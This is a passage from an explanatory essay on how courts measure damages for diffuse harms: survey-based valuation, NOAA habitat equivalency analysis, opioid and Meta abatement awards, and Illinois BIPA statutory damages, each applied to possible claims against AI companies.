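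Comparisons of hypothetical and real payments have their own weakness, because researchers can seldom charge people a real tax to protect a distant wetland. Many experiments use donations instead, which give people a reason to exaggerate when the payment is hypothetical and to give less than the wetland is worth to them when it is real. The measured gap combines both errors, so it could overstate the error in a well-designed tax vote. But a defendant facing a $1 billion claim is entitled to ask how much of it is exaggeration, and nobody can answer that precisely for nonuse value.

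### Fat tails

Ideally, support in a survey falls close to zero at the highest price. A survey has a *fat tail* when many people still vote yes at that price, as 28 percent did in the BP survey. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 data sets and found that an average of 23 percent of respondents said yes at or near the highest price. Those respondents might be willing to pay much more than that, or they might have ignored the price.

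When survey data have fat tails, the estimate depends on the choice of statistical method. Whitehead and colleagues first applied six common methods to a tidy textbook example, and all six gave estimates between $18 and $21. In the real data sets, the average estimate was 332 with the cautious lower-bound method and more than 1,000 with some of the others. The studies used different currencies, so these amounts mean little in themselves, but the choice of method could triple the average.

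Some of the best evidence that people ignore the price comes from Whitehead himself. He surveyed people about a seabird sanctuary and deliberately included prices higher than he might otherwise have chosen. Using a statistical model, he estimated a 36 percent chance that a respondent ignored the price when voting. Willingness to pay fell by half when he accounted for this.

This result is unusually credible because it comes from a defender of the method. He sees it as a way to improve surveys, and it may be one. But someone who would gladly pay any of the listed prices votes exactly like someone who never looked at them. The model has to use assumptions to tell them apart, so the corrected figure could be too low. In court, the plaintiff's expert would present the full estimate, the defendant's expert would present half of it, and both could cite published research.

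Other chapters in McFadden and Train's book report still less attention from respondents. Leamer and Lustig estimated that only about a quarter of the people in one survey on endangered marine species paid full attention to both costs and benefits. Another team asked 1,224 people many follow-up questions and found only two whose answers met every standard of rationality. This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because almost anyone will fail some standard if asked enough questions, and few shoppers would pass a similar test about their groceries.

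### Who paid for the research

Most of this evidence comes from researchers working for a client. Exxon paid economists to examine contingent valuation after its 1989 spill, and Hausman edited their conference papers into a book in 1993. BP paid for similar work after its 2010 spill. According to Whitehead, BP funded every chapter of McFadden and Train's book except one by McFadden. Whitehead also recalls that when he presented early work arguing that surveys might overstate nonuse value, he heard side comments that he should be working for Exxon.

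Defenders of survey-based damages also had clients. Governments that sue for damages have as clear an interest in a high estimate as oil companies have in a low one. Governments paid Carson and others for the Exxon Valdez, BP and Oklahoma surveys, and Whitehead discloses that he worked for Florida on its claim against BP.

Funding is a reason to check the work, but a court can't use it to decide which side is right. The bird study's averages would be just as awkward if a university had paid for them. Results that go against a researcher's own side deserve extra weight. The main examples here are Whitehead's halved estimate and his admission that fat tails push estimates up. A comparable concession from the critics would be harder to find, although Hausman says he was once more optimistic about the method than Diamond was.

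### What courts have done with the surveys

US courts have allowed agencies to use contingent valuation. A federal appeals court upheld its use in the rules for hazardous waste in 1989 and upheld the rules for oil spills in 1997. Israel, Martin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods in environmental litigation* that this approval has meant little in practice. They were writing as advocates, since Martin was senior counsel at BP America, but their account of the cases is detailed.

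The most important case concerned DDT and other chemicals on the seabed near Los Angeles. Federal and state governments sued Montrose Chemical and other companies, and NOAA commissioned a survey. Interviewers told respondents that wildlife would take 50 years to recover naturally, or five years if the government covered the pollution. They then asked respondents to vote on a tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The researchers estimated the public's loss at $575 million.

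The survey also told respondents that peregrine falcons along the coast had been unable to hatch any eggs. The government's experts later admitted that they had no evidence of this and that the falcon population was growing. The companies found similar problems with the descriptions of eagles and fish. The government argued that the basic story was right and that a jury could take the errors into account. In April 2000 the judge excluded the survey, along with a report on a follow-up survey about eagles and one species of fish.

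The Montrose judge objected that the researchers had valued one set of injuries while the government was trying to prove another. The judge did not reject contingent valuation in general. But this standard is difficult to meet because researchers must write the questionnaire long before a trial establishes the facts. Even a small error may change the answers in ways nobody can work out afterward. If a respondent voted yes partly because of the falcons, researchers cannot tell how she would have voted had the survey left them out.

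An Idaho court had applied similar reasoning in 1991 in *Idaho v. Southern Refrigerated Transport*, after a truck spilled pesticide into the Little Salmon River and killed steelhead trout. The state relied on an existing survey, in which a regional power council had asked people how much they would add to their electric bills to double the salmon and steelhead in the whole Columbia River Basin. The court called valuing the lost fish this way "conjecture and speculation." Given the evidence on scope and embedding, the court was right to be suspicious, because nobody could know how much of the value people placed on doubling the fish in an entire basin applied to a small loss in one river.

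The third case shows that defendants will use these surveys when the results favor them. After the tanker American Trader spilled oil off California, the plaintiffs valued each lost beach trip at $13.19. The defendants countered with a survey in which most people said they would stop visiting a site if it charged an entrance fee. The jury chose $13.19. Its reasons are unknown, and Whitehead cites an account that found problems with the defendants' survey, so the verdict is weak evidence about the method as a whole.

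Israel and colleagues concluded that no court had relied on a contingent valuation survey to set damages in a natural resource case. Their count ends in 2017, covers a small number of cases, and leaves out settlements, including Exxon Valdez. The surveys are not always inadmissible. In 1997, a federal court in Montana refused to exclude the state's survey in a case against the mining company ARCO. Trustees have nonetheless become reluctant to use them. After the BP spill, the governments said in their final restoration plan that they had not completed their survey or relied on it. BP had paid for much of their other research but refused to pay for the nonuse surveys.

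Consumer cases may be a closer guide to claims against AI companies. In *Price v. Philip Morris*, an expert for smokers of "light" cigarettes used an online survey to estimate the discount they would demand if they knew the product was more hazardous than a truly safer version. The estimate was 92.3 percent, or $7.1 billion for 1.14 million smokers. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict for other reasons, but a concurring opinion criticized the survey for asking people to imagine a safer cigarette that did not exist. Users of a chatbot that leaked their data could face the same objection if their expert asked how much less they would pay for it than for a perfectly secure one.

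### A survey about an AI harm whose facts are in dispute

The Montrose decision would be a serious obstacle in the Chat & Ask AI case, because it may take a trial to establish whether anyone besides the security researcher accessed the exposed messages. If interviewers tell respondents that criminals have the messages and the evidence later shows that only the researcher saw them, the estimate will be for a leak that didn't happen. The estimate will be too low if interviewers describe only the researcher's access and stolen messages later appear online.

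One solution is to write several versions of the survey and let the court choose one after it has found the facts. Each version needs its own respondents, however. Whitehead suggests at least 40 at each price even in a poorly funded study, so five versions with five prices would need 1,000 people. Matching the roughly 180 people per price in Oklahoma's main survey would take about 4,500. The versions would also be useful only if people's answers differed sensibly between them. If respondents offered $80 whether one stranger or a million had read the messages, having several versions wouldn't help the court.

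Lawyers could not safely borrow a general survey about the value of privacy either, for the reason Idaho lost. Using a separate survey for each defendant could also inflate total damages. Suppose five AI companies have each made the news a little less reliable, and five plaintiffs each survey the public about one company. If the Oklahoma results are any guide, the five awards could add up to several times what people would pay to undo all the damage at once. A court could avoid this by valuing the whole loss in one survey and dividing it among the companies, but it would then need other evidence of each company's share.

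A survey about harm to the news would have to begin by telling respondents how reliable the news would have been without the companies' products, and the two sides would disagree about that more than about anything else in the case. Respondents would also have strong opinions about the media, which few people have about seabirds, and might vote on those opinions instead of the description. Careful wording can't fix these problems. The plaintiff would have to prove how much damage the products had done before a survey had something definite to value.

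## Charging the cost of repair

For some losses without a market price, courts can make the defendant pay the cost of repair, as they would for a broken shop window. Nobody then has to work out what the public would have paid to prevent the damage.

Charging the cost of repair is attractive mainly because both sides can check that cost. If trustees claim $3 million to replant a marsh, the defendant can ask other contractors for bids, and any judge can understand a bid of $2 million as evidence. Neither side can get bids for the existence value of a seabird. NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a guide to sizing repair projects, also allows the defendant to do the work itself if the result meets standards set by the trustees. A defendant that thinks the trustees have inflated the cost can then replant the marsh for less and keep the difference.

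The money also goes toward repairing the harm. US trustees have to spend what they recover on restoration, so starting with the restoration projects is more direct. If they had won $17.2 billion from BP based on the survey, they would still have had to find $17.2 billion worth of useful projects.

But bids settle only the price of a given repair. The two sides can still disagree about how much repair the defendant owes, which is the harder question in cases about marshes, opioids and social media.

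### The Ohio decision

The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay when hazardous substances damage natural resources. In 1986, the Department of the Interior wrote rules that normally let trustees recover the cost of restoration or the lost use value, whichever was less. Ohio, several other states and environmental groups challenged the rules, and in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down the "whichever was less" limit.

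The judges gave the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The lost use value of the seals would be the market price of their pelts, about $15 each. For a colony of 1,000, the polluter would owe $15,000 for the seals even if restoring the colony cost $2 million.

The court concluded that Congress had wanted restoration cost to be the usual measure of damages. Congress had told trustees to spend the damages on restoring or replacing the resource, which would make little sense if awards were usually too small to pay for that. The judges also thought Congress had doubted that market prices could measure the worth of a natural resource.

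The court allowed exceptions where restoration is impossible or its cost is grossly out of proportion to the resource's use value. It let the department decide what counts as grossly disproportionate, and mentioned a limit of three times use value as one option. The same decision upheld contingent valuation, so trustees could still use a survey for losses that restoration did not cover.

### Making up for the wait

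Restoring a damaged marsh does not make up for the years when the public had to do without it, so trustees plan two kinds of work. *Primary restoration* returns the marsh to its baseline, for example by replanting it. *Compensatory restoration* makes up for the interim loss, usually by creating or improving marsh nearby.

The cost of the compensatory project depends on how primary restoration is done. Replanting the marsh quickly is expensive but shortens the interim loss, so the compensatory project can be smaller. If trustees let the marsh recover by itself, primary restoration costs nothing, but the compensatory project has to be larger.

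*Habitat equivalency analysis* is a way to work out the size of the compensatory project. It measures habitat by its *services*, the useful things it does for wildlife and people, such as sheltering young fish or filtering water. An acre that provides its normal services for one year supplies one *service-acre-year*. The new project must add as many service-acre-years as the spill took away, with later years counting for less than earlier ones. NOAA's formula, slightly simplified, is:

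P = J × (Vj / Vp) × (L / G)

L = the sum over all years of d × (bj − xj) / bj

G = the sum over all years of d × (xp − bp) / bj

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the size of the replacement project, and J is the size of the damaged area, both in acres.
- Vj and Vp are the values of a unit of services from the damaged habitat and from the replacement.
- bj is the baseline level of services per acre in the damaged habitat, and xj is the actual average level in a given year.
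- bp is the level of services per acre at the replacement site before the project, and xp is the average level in a given year afterward.
- d is the discount factor for that year, equal to 1 / (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years since the date used for the claim.
- L is therefore the discounted loss per damaged acre, and G is the discounted gain per replacement acre.

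Discounting reflects the assumption that people would rather have a healthy marsh now than later. NOAA suggests a rate of about 3 percent, so a service provided next year counts for about 97 percent as much as the same service today.

### A marsh, worked through

In a made-up example from NOAA's guide, oil covers 20 acres of marsh in 2000 and cuts the marsh's services in half. Services stay at 50 percent for two years and then recover steadily over the next eight.

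In 2000, the public loses half the services of 20 acres, or 10 service-acre-years. It loses another 10 in 2001, which count as 9.71 after discounting. In 2002 the marsh starts to recover, and the loss falls to 9.375, or 8.84 after discounting. The discounted losses over all ten years add up to 55.106, which is J × L in the formula.

The replacement site is a nearby marsh that provides 25 percent of normal services. After planting, it improves steadily for ten years, reaches 100 percent at the end of 2011 and stays there forever. Each acre gains 21.015 discounted service-acre-years. If the services from both places are equally valuable, Vj / Vp is 1, and the defendant owes 55.106 / 21.015 = 2.62 acres. At an invented price of $100,000 an acre, that would cost $262,000, in addition to the cost of replanting the original marsh.

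A new marsh of 2.62 acres can make up for damage to 20 acres because the damaged marsh recovers within ten years, while the new one keeps working forever. About 86 percent of the new marsh's gain comes after 2011, so the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the distant future, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Discounted loss | Discounted gain per acre | Acres owed |
|---|---|---|---|
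| NOAA's example | 55.106 | 21.015 | 2.62 |
| Each new acre adds half as many services | 55.106 | 10.508 | 5.24 |
| The new marsh peaks at half the old marsh's level | 55.106 | 7.005 | 7.87 |
| The added services end after 2011 | 55.106 | 2.954 | 18.65 |
| The discount rate is 7 percent | 49.715 | 7.279 | 6.83 |

If each replacement acre adds half as much service, the defendant usually owes twice as many acres. In NOAA's example, the replacement site already provides 25 percent of normal services. If planting raises it only to 50 percent instead of 100, each acre gains 25 percentage points instead of 75, so the defendant owes three times as many acres. A lawyer who compared only the final levels, 50 and 100 percent, would ask for twice as many acres and could settle for two-thirds of the proper amount.

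These variations change the bill by a factor of seven, even though the price of an acre stays the same. That range is wider than the one researchers got from the Exxon Valdez survey by switching between statistics. But the assumptions are easier to argue about, because an ecologist can check how many marshes planted 20 years ago survived.

### What the calculation leaves out

Setting Vj / Vp to 1 assumes that the public values the new services as much as the lost ones. NOAA recognizes that this can be wrong even for similar habitats. A marsh that filters water above a shellfish bed is more useful than the same marsh beside a fast-moving river. People may also care where the replacement marsh is. If it is 40 miles away, some families lose a fishing spot and others gain one.

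Trustees can reduce this problem by choosing a similar site close to the damage. They can also adjust the ratio, but then someone has to estimate the two values, perhaps with a survey, and the method loses much of its appeal.

The choice of what to measure raises a similar problem. In NOAA's example, local experts treat the density of grass shrimp as a sign of the marsh's general health, so a marsh with half its usual shrimp is counted as providing half its usual services. If the oil had also driven away nearly all the wading birds, shrimp density would understate the loss. Trustees can combine several measures into an index, but they must then decide how much weight to give shrimp relative to birds, which is a judgment about value even though it doesn't put a dollar figure on the loss.

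It also works only for fairly small changes. NOAA points out that an additional salmon is worth more after a failed harvest than in a good year. If a spill destroyed most of a region's marsh, each remaining acre would be worth more, so replacing the lost services one for one would undercompensate the public.

Economists also object that the repair may not be worth its cost. Suppose the public values a pond at $1 million and restoring it costs $10 million. A company that is certain it would have to pay for restoration will spend up to $10 million to avoid a $1 million loss. That is wasteful, and the people who use the pond might prefer the money spent on something else.

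Interior's rules list cost-effectiveness and the balance of costs and benefits among the factors that trustees weigh when they choose a plan, but neither factor is decisive. Defenders of restoration can also question the $1 million estimate. If it includes nonuse value, it may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and a court should hesitate to cancel a repair because of it. A rough estimate is still good enough to catch extreme cases, such as spending $100 million on a pond that the public values at $1 million. The exception in *Ohio* for grossly disproportionate costs seems about right, because it relies on valuation only in such cases.

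The most serious objection to the method is that it fails for some of the worst losses, because they have no equivalent. Trustees cannot replace an extinct species or a sacred site, however many acres the polluter buys. NOAA's guide says that when the lost and replacement services are not comparable, trustees should consider estimating values instead.

### The 2026 rule

Carefully assessing a small spill can cost more than the damages are worth. On July 13, 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) published a final rule that opens a simplified procedure to many more claims over hazardous substances. The old procedure used two formulas, one for coasts and one for the Great Lakes, and its legal advantage applied only to damages of $100,000 or less. Under the new rule, which took effect on August 12, trustees can use the simplified procedure in any environment for claims they expect to be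 under $5 million, and for larger claims if all the parties agree. They can choose among standard methods, including equivalency analysis.

The legal advantage is a *rebuttable presumption*. In court, the judge starts by assuming that the trustees' figure is correct, and the defendant has to produce evidence against it. Without the presumption, the trustees would have to prove the figure. The defendant can still win by showing, for example, that the replacement marsh will grow faster than the trustees assumed. Full assessments carry the same presumption if trustees follow the department's rules. Several commenters on the draft asked for guidance on how it would work in practice, and the department promised to write some.

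The simplified procedure also requires the agreement of all the trustees taking part and of at least one company that may be responsible for the damage. That company must pay the reasonable costs of the assessment and give the trustees at least one more year to sue. The trustees must publish their assumptions and uncertainties and allow at least 30 days for comments.

A company can withdraw if it dislikes the likely result of the assessment, so the presumption may matter more in negotiations than in trials. The money saved by a simplified assessment is probably the bigger benefit. The Department of the Interior estimates that a simplified assessment costs a little over $500,000 and a full one more than $2 million. Of 57 claims settled between 1992 and 2023, 36 would have fallen under the new limit.

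A privacy regulator could borrow this idea for data leaks by publishing a standard worksheet for calculating the cost of warning users, tracing copies and getting them deleted. Courts could then presume that the result is correct. Trustees can at least use decades of research on how marshes recover, but the regulator would start with very little evidence about how well each step works.

### Repair bills in the opioid cases

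Mental health and public knowledge have no trustees, so governments have used the law of *public nuisance*, which covers unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air. The usual remedy is *abatement*, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to end it. In 2017, a California appeals court approved an abatement fund in *People v. ConAgra*, a lead paint case. The companies had to pay in advance to make homes safe, but the local governments could not recover money they had already spent.

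In the opioid cases, governments applied this approach, previously used for lead paint, to addiction. Their experts listed the programs needed, such as addiction treatment, training for doctors and care for newborns exposed to the drugs. They estimated how many people would need each program, multiplied that number by the cost per person, and added up the costs over the years. The judge could then reduce the total to account for other companies and causes.

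In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million. The state had asked for about $17 billion over 30 years, but the judge found that it had proved only the first year's costs. The company then pointed out that he had priced one program at nearly $108 million when the correct figure was nearly $108,000, and he cut the award to $465 million. The correction is a good argument for itemizing repair costs, because nobody could have found such an error if a jury had simply named a sum for the public's suffering.

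Three years later, a federal judge in Ohio ordered CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties $650.6 million over 15 years. He set the amount at about a third of what he thought abatement would cost, because he held others responsible for the rest.

Neither award survived. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled in 2021 that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful drug. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred claims like the counties'. But in 2025 a federal appeals court concluded that West Virginia's law allows abatement payments, in a case where local governments had sought about $2.5 billion over 15 years. A developer's exposure to an AI nuisance claim could likewise depend heavily on which state sues.

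### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, set at a fixed sum per violation. The state then asked a judge for an abatement plan that would cost $3.712 billion over 15 years, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million. He gave his reasons in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The total includes $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for awareness and prevention, $15 million for referring and coordinating patients, and $9 million for running and evaluating the programs.

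Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to limit the remedy. It argued that a factory owner might have to stop the emissions and cure the harm they had caused, but not close the factory or pay for unrelated illnesses. The judge accepted the comparison but still ruled against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The privacy association IAPP titled its commentary *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, a reference to the Superfund law behind the *Ohio* case.

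The judge reduced the state's estimate in several ways. He allowed five years of spending instead of 15, because a longer plan would treat harms that did not yet exist. He excluded the cost of new hospitals and clinics. He also reduced the amount to account for Meta's market share, although he had cited *ConAgra* for the principle that one company can be liable for a nuisance that others helped create.

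The market share deduction is hard to check because the judge gave no figure for Meta's share. If the state's costs had been spread evenly, five years would have cost about $1.24 billion, more than twice the $567 million award. Part of the remaining difference must come from the deduction. Meta and the state can argue about the price of a therapist, but neither can reproduce the award from the order. A judge in an AI case could avoid this problem by publishing the calculation line by line.

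The choice of period matters even more. The Oklahoma judge awarded the cost of one year of abatement, the New Mexico judge five years and the Ohio judge 15. Treating a patient costs roughly the same in all three cases. As with the marsh, the unit cost of repair was easier to establish than how much repair was needed.

A repair bill also needs a baseline, because some teenagers would have been depressed even without Instagram. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico accepted an expert's estimate that 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not established that social media causes such harm. The estimate covers all social media, so it cannot show how much Meta contributed. It also relies on a 2023 student survey, and the analysis could adjust only for the other influences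 that the survey recorded.

Abatement leaves out the interim loss. It deals with harm that is still going on or is likely to happen, so a teenager who was miserable in 2021 and has since recovered gets nothing from the fund. New Mexico does allow some damages for public nuisance, but the person or government suing has to show a special injury that differs from the general public's. This rule is a serious obstacle for diffuse harms, such as a small loss of trust in the news, because everyone suffers the same injury.

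Much of the order concerns how Meta runs its platforms. For example, Meta must silence most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with them. Such changes may do more good than the fund, but the judgment puts no dollar value on them, so the $567 million understates what the ruling costs Meta.

Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Later that month it agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims over diffuse digital harm can therefore produce very large payments, but the total alone gives little guidance on the cost of repair, because companies also settle to avoid penalties, legal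 fees and bad publicity.

### Deleting data and retraining models

The obvious repair for leaked conversations is to delete the copies. This works best when the company knows who has them. For example, a court could order a chat platform to get tracking companies to delete the messages it sent them. The work would have a price, and an auditor could check the result.

If criminals have copied the messages, the company cannot realistically get every copy deleted. It can fix the faulty setting, warn users, search for stolen messages online and pay for help for users who are blackmailed. These steps limit further harm, and contractors can bid on them, so a court can estimate their cost. But they do not make the messages secret again, and the company cannot offer users an equivalent secret as a replacement. A court that charged only for repair would therefore undercharge most when the damage was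 permanent.

The cost of repair could also be very small. In the Chat & Ask AI case, if the security researcher was the only outsider who saw the messages, closing the gap and deleting any copies might be a nearly complete repair. The cost of this work would be a sensible measure of the remaining harm, but charging only that amount would give other companies little reason to be careful, since they could wait for a leak and then pay for a cheap fix.

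Repair can work well for some users of AI companions. A company whose new model has upset people can bring back the old one, as OpenAI did for paying users in August 2025 after complaints about the loss of GPT-4o. The cost of running an old model is easy to calculate. But if the company withdrew the model because it was encouraging users to harm themselves, bringing it back would put users at risk again.

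Trained models are harder to repair than databases. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and each conversation used in training may affect many of them slightly. Deleting the conversation afterward doesn't undo those effects, and the model may still be able to reproduce some of the text. The surest remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the data, which can cost more than $100 million for a large model.

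One cheaper method is to train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that removing one conversation means retraining only one part. Developers must plan for this before training begins, and it can make the system less capable. Another method is to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. Researchers have sometimes recovered the supposedly removed information from such models, so a court would need good tests before accepting this as a repair.

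US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The agency had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of users who had closed their accounts. The order stopped Everalbum from profiting from the data, but the users received no money.

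In New Mexico, the judge ordered Meta to delete the accounts of children under 13 and all the personal information it had collected from them. He refused to order changes to the design of its recommendation algorithms, writing that the state's requests were too vague and would probably conflict with the First Amendment and with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. An order to delete a named set of data avoids much of this difficulty because an auditor can tell whether the company has complied.

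When a court orders a company to retrain its model, the repair may cost more than it is worth. Suppose retraining costs $100 million. If the company misused the private chats of 25 million people, the repair costs $4 per person, which seems reasonable. If it misused the chats of 1,000 people, the repair costs $100,000 per person, and most of them would probably rather have the money. A court could order retraining in the first case and cash in the second, but it would need another way to decide how much cash.

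## Fixing the amount by law

A legislature can set damages in advance, for example at $1,000 for each person whose data a company misuses. US privacy, consumer and copyright laws often provide for these statutory damages, and technology companies have paid some very large settlements under them.

If a law sets the damages for each person, nobody has to survey the public or design a repair to work out the amount. But the legislature still has to choose the sum, and one that works well in a lawsuit by 100 people can produce an absurd total in a lawsuit by 10 million.

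### What a fixed sum solves

A fixed sum can make small losses worth suing over. If a chatbot company leaks its users' messages and the average user loses $30, a law that entitles each of them to $1,000 plus legal fees gives them a reason to go to court.

Victims also don't have to prove an injury that may leave no trace. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a mother could sue the amusement park company Six Flags, which had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. She did not claim that anyone had misused the print or that the family had lost money, but the court held that the violation of her son's legal rights was enough of an injury.

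Companies know in advance what a violation will cost. A park deciding whether to hand out consent forms can compare the cost of the forms with $1,000 per visitor. When obeying the law is this cheap, it matters less if the fixed sum is far above the real loss, because any company can avoid paying it.

A high fixed sum does more harm when precautions are expensive or companies can't tell whether the law covers them, because they may then withhold harmless products. In 2018, Google did not offer people in Illinois a popular feature that matched their selfies with faces in paintings, apparently because of the state's privacy law.

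### The Illinois act

That law is the Illinois General Assembly's 2008 *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), which covers biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry. Legislators were worried that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint, so there is no repair cost to claim. Before collecting any biometric identifiers, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release.

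The section on lawsuits, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Victims who can prove a larger loss, such as $20,000 lost to a blackmailer, can recover that amount instead. The section gives no reason for choosing $1,000 over $100 or $10,000.

The best-known case under BIPA concerned a Facebook feature that recognized faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. The judge rejected an earlier version of the settlement, partly because it discounted the statutory damages too heavily. Facebook then added $100 million, and the judge approved the $650 million settlement, calling it a landmark (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, Northern District of California, 2021).

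The discount was still very large. TheWrap's *Facebook Reaches $650 Million Settlement in Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reported 1,571,608 claim forms. About 22 percent of the class filed claims, so the class had roughly 7 million members. Facebook would have owed $7 billion at $1,000 per member, or $35 billion at $5,000. The settlement came to around $90 per member before legal fees, which is 9 percent of $1,000.

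Each person who filed a claim was due at least $345, but only because most people didn't file. If everyone had, the same money would have paid about $76 each. The claims rate was still far above the 4 to 9 percent that the judge considered typical. The lawyers had consulted a behavioral economist, and as a result anyone leaving the claims website without filing had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to other people. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people whose faces Facebook had scanned got no money, so the settlement did more to make Facebook pay than to compensate its users.

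### Counting violations

BIPA sets its damages "for each violation," and for years it was unclear how to count violations. The fast-food chain White Castle required employees to scan their fingerprints to see pay stubs and use computers. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, said the company had done this for about a decade before asking for her consent. White Castle argued that only the first scan could violate the law.

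The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), Justice Rochford wrote for the majority that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission to an outside company. White Castle estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or 358 scans at $5,000 each.

The dissenting justices argued that a worker loses control of her fingerprint only once, just as you can tell someone your middle name many times but disclose it only once. The majority answered partly that if later scans cost nothing extra, a company that has already broken the law has little reason to stop. The dissent describes the loss better, since White Castle learned nothing new from the hundredth scan. The majority is right about the incentive, but a court could deal with it more cheaply by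 ordering the company to stop.

The majority suggested that the legislature reconsider the damages, and the legislature amended the law in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. A worker like Cothron could still seek one sum for collection and another for disclosure. For 9,500 workers, the two sums would total between $19 million and $95 million.

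White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 a worker. The $17 billion estimate was therefore a poor guide to what the company would pay, though it probably affected how hard the two sides bargained.

### The amendment and pending cases

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits that had already begun. At least three federal district courts and several state courts decided that it did not apply to them, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed three such rulings. One plaintiff, the truck driver Reginald Clay, said that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, his claim was worth $7.5 million.

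Chief Judge Brennan (2026), in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not companies' duties. Illinois courts apply such changes to pending cases, so the most Clay could recover for the repeated collection fell to $5,000. Lawyers expected the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, however, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue. The law firm also warned that smaller claims might no longer meet the minimum amounts for federal court. If so, some plaintiffs could end up back in state court, where the ruling is not binding.

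Brennan also agreed with a remark in the White Castle decision that damages under BIPA appear to be discretionary. The law provides that a winning plaintiff "may recover" the sums, so a judge could award less. That discretion had already affected the first BIPA case to reach a jury, against the railroad BNSF. The judge multiplied $5,000 by 45,600 violations to get $228 million, then threw out the award because a jury should have decided the amount. BNSF settled for $75 million.

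Judicial discretion protects companies from ruin, but it loses much of the advantage of a fixed sum. A company can no longer know in advance how much it would owe, and a judge who may award anything from nothing to $5,000 needs some idea of what the loss was worth, which the fixed sum was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One sum for 100 people or 10 million

Counting people instead of scans removes the strangest results, but it doesn't make the total reasonable. If one user in 1,000 in the chatbot leak example loses $20,000 to blackmail and the others suffer worry valued at $10, the average loss is about $30. These amounts are invented, but we can compare them with Illinois's two sums.

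| Number of users | Plausible total loss | Damages at $1,000 each | Damages at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | $300,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 10 million | $300 million | $10 billion | $50 billion |

At $1,000 each, the company pays about 33 times the loss in every row, but the justification for paying that much weakens as the number of people grows. When 100 people have lost $3,000 between them, a lawyer's fees would use up the whole amount in a day or two, so there would be no lawsuit unless the law awarded much more than the loss. Lawyers would compete for a case in which 10 million people have lost $300 million, even if the law allowed only $30 each.

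Small leaks are also easier to hide. If a company expects to pay for only one small leak in 33, charging it 33 times the loss gives it about the right incentive. A leak affecting 10 million people will probably make the news, so the same multiple would be far too high.

Total damages can still be large even if each person receives only one payment. In a lawsuit over Apple's Photos app, the plaintiffs say that the app makes a "faceprint" of people in users' photos without written consent. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported that as many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each, or $32.5 billion in total.

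Apple says it cannot read the faceprints that it syncs through its servers. If that is true, the typical user's loss may be tiny. A federal judge nevertheless let most of the case continue on September 30, 2026, ruling that encryption does not prevent Apple from controlling the data on its servers (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). She also removed one of three groups of plaintiffs, so the $32.5 billion figure is out of date. The law has fixed the damages per violation since 2008, but it is still undecided whether Apple committed one, and a trial must settle whether the faceprints count as scans of face geometry at all.

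Some laws limit total damages. Under the federal Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, statutory damages in a class action cannot exceed $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For 10 million borrowers, that is at most 10 cents each, which would do little to deter a large bank. A sliding scale would work better. A law could allow $1,000 each for the first 1,000 victims, $100 for the next 99,000 and $20 for everyone after that. For 10 million users, the total would be about $209 million, which is much closer than $10 billion to the $300 million loss in the example.

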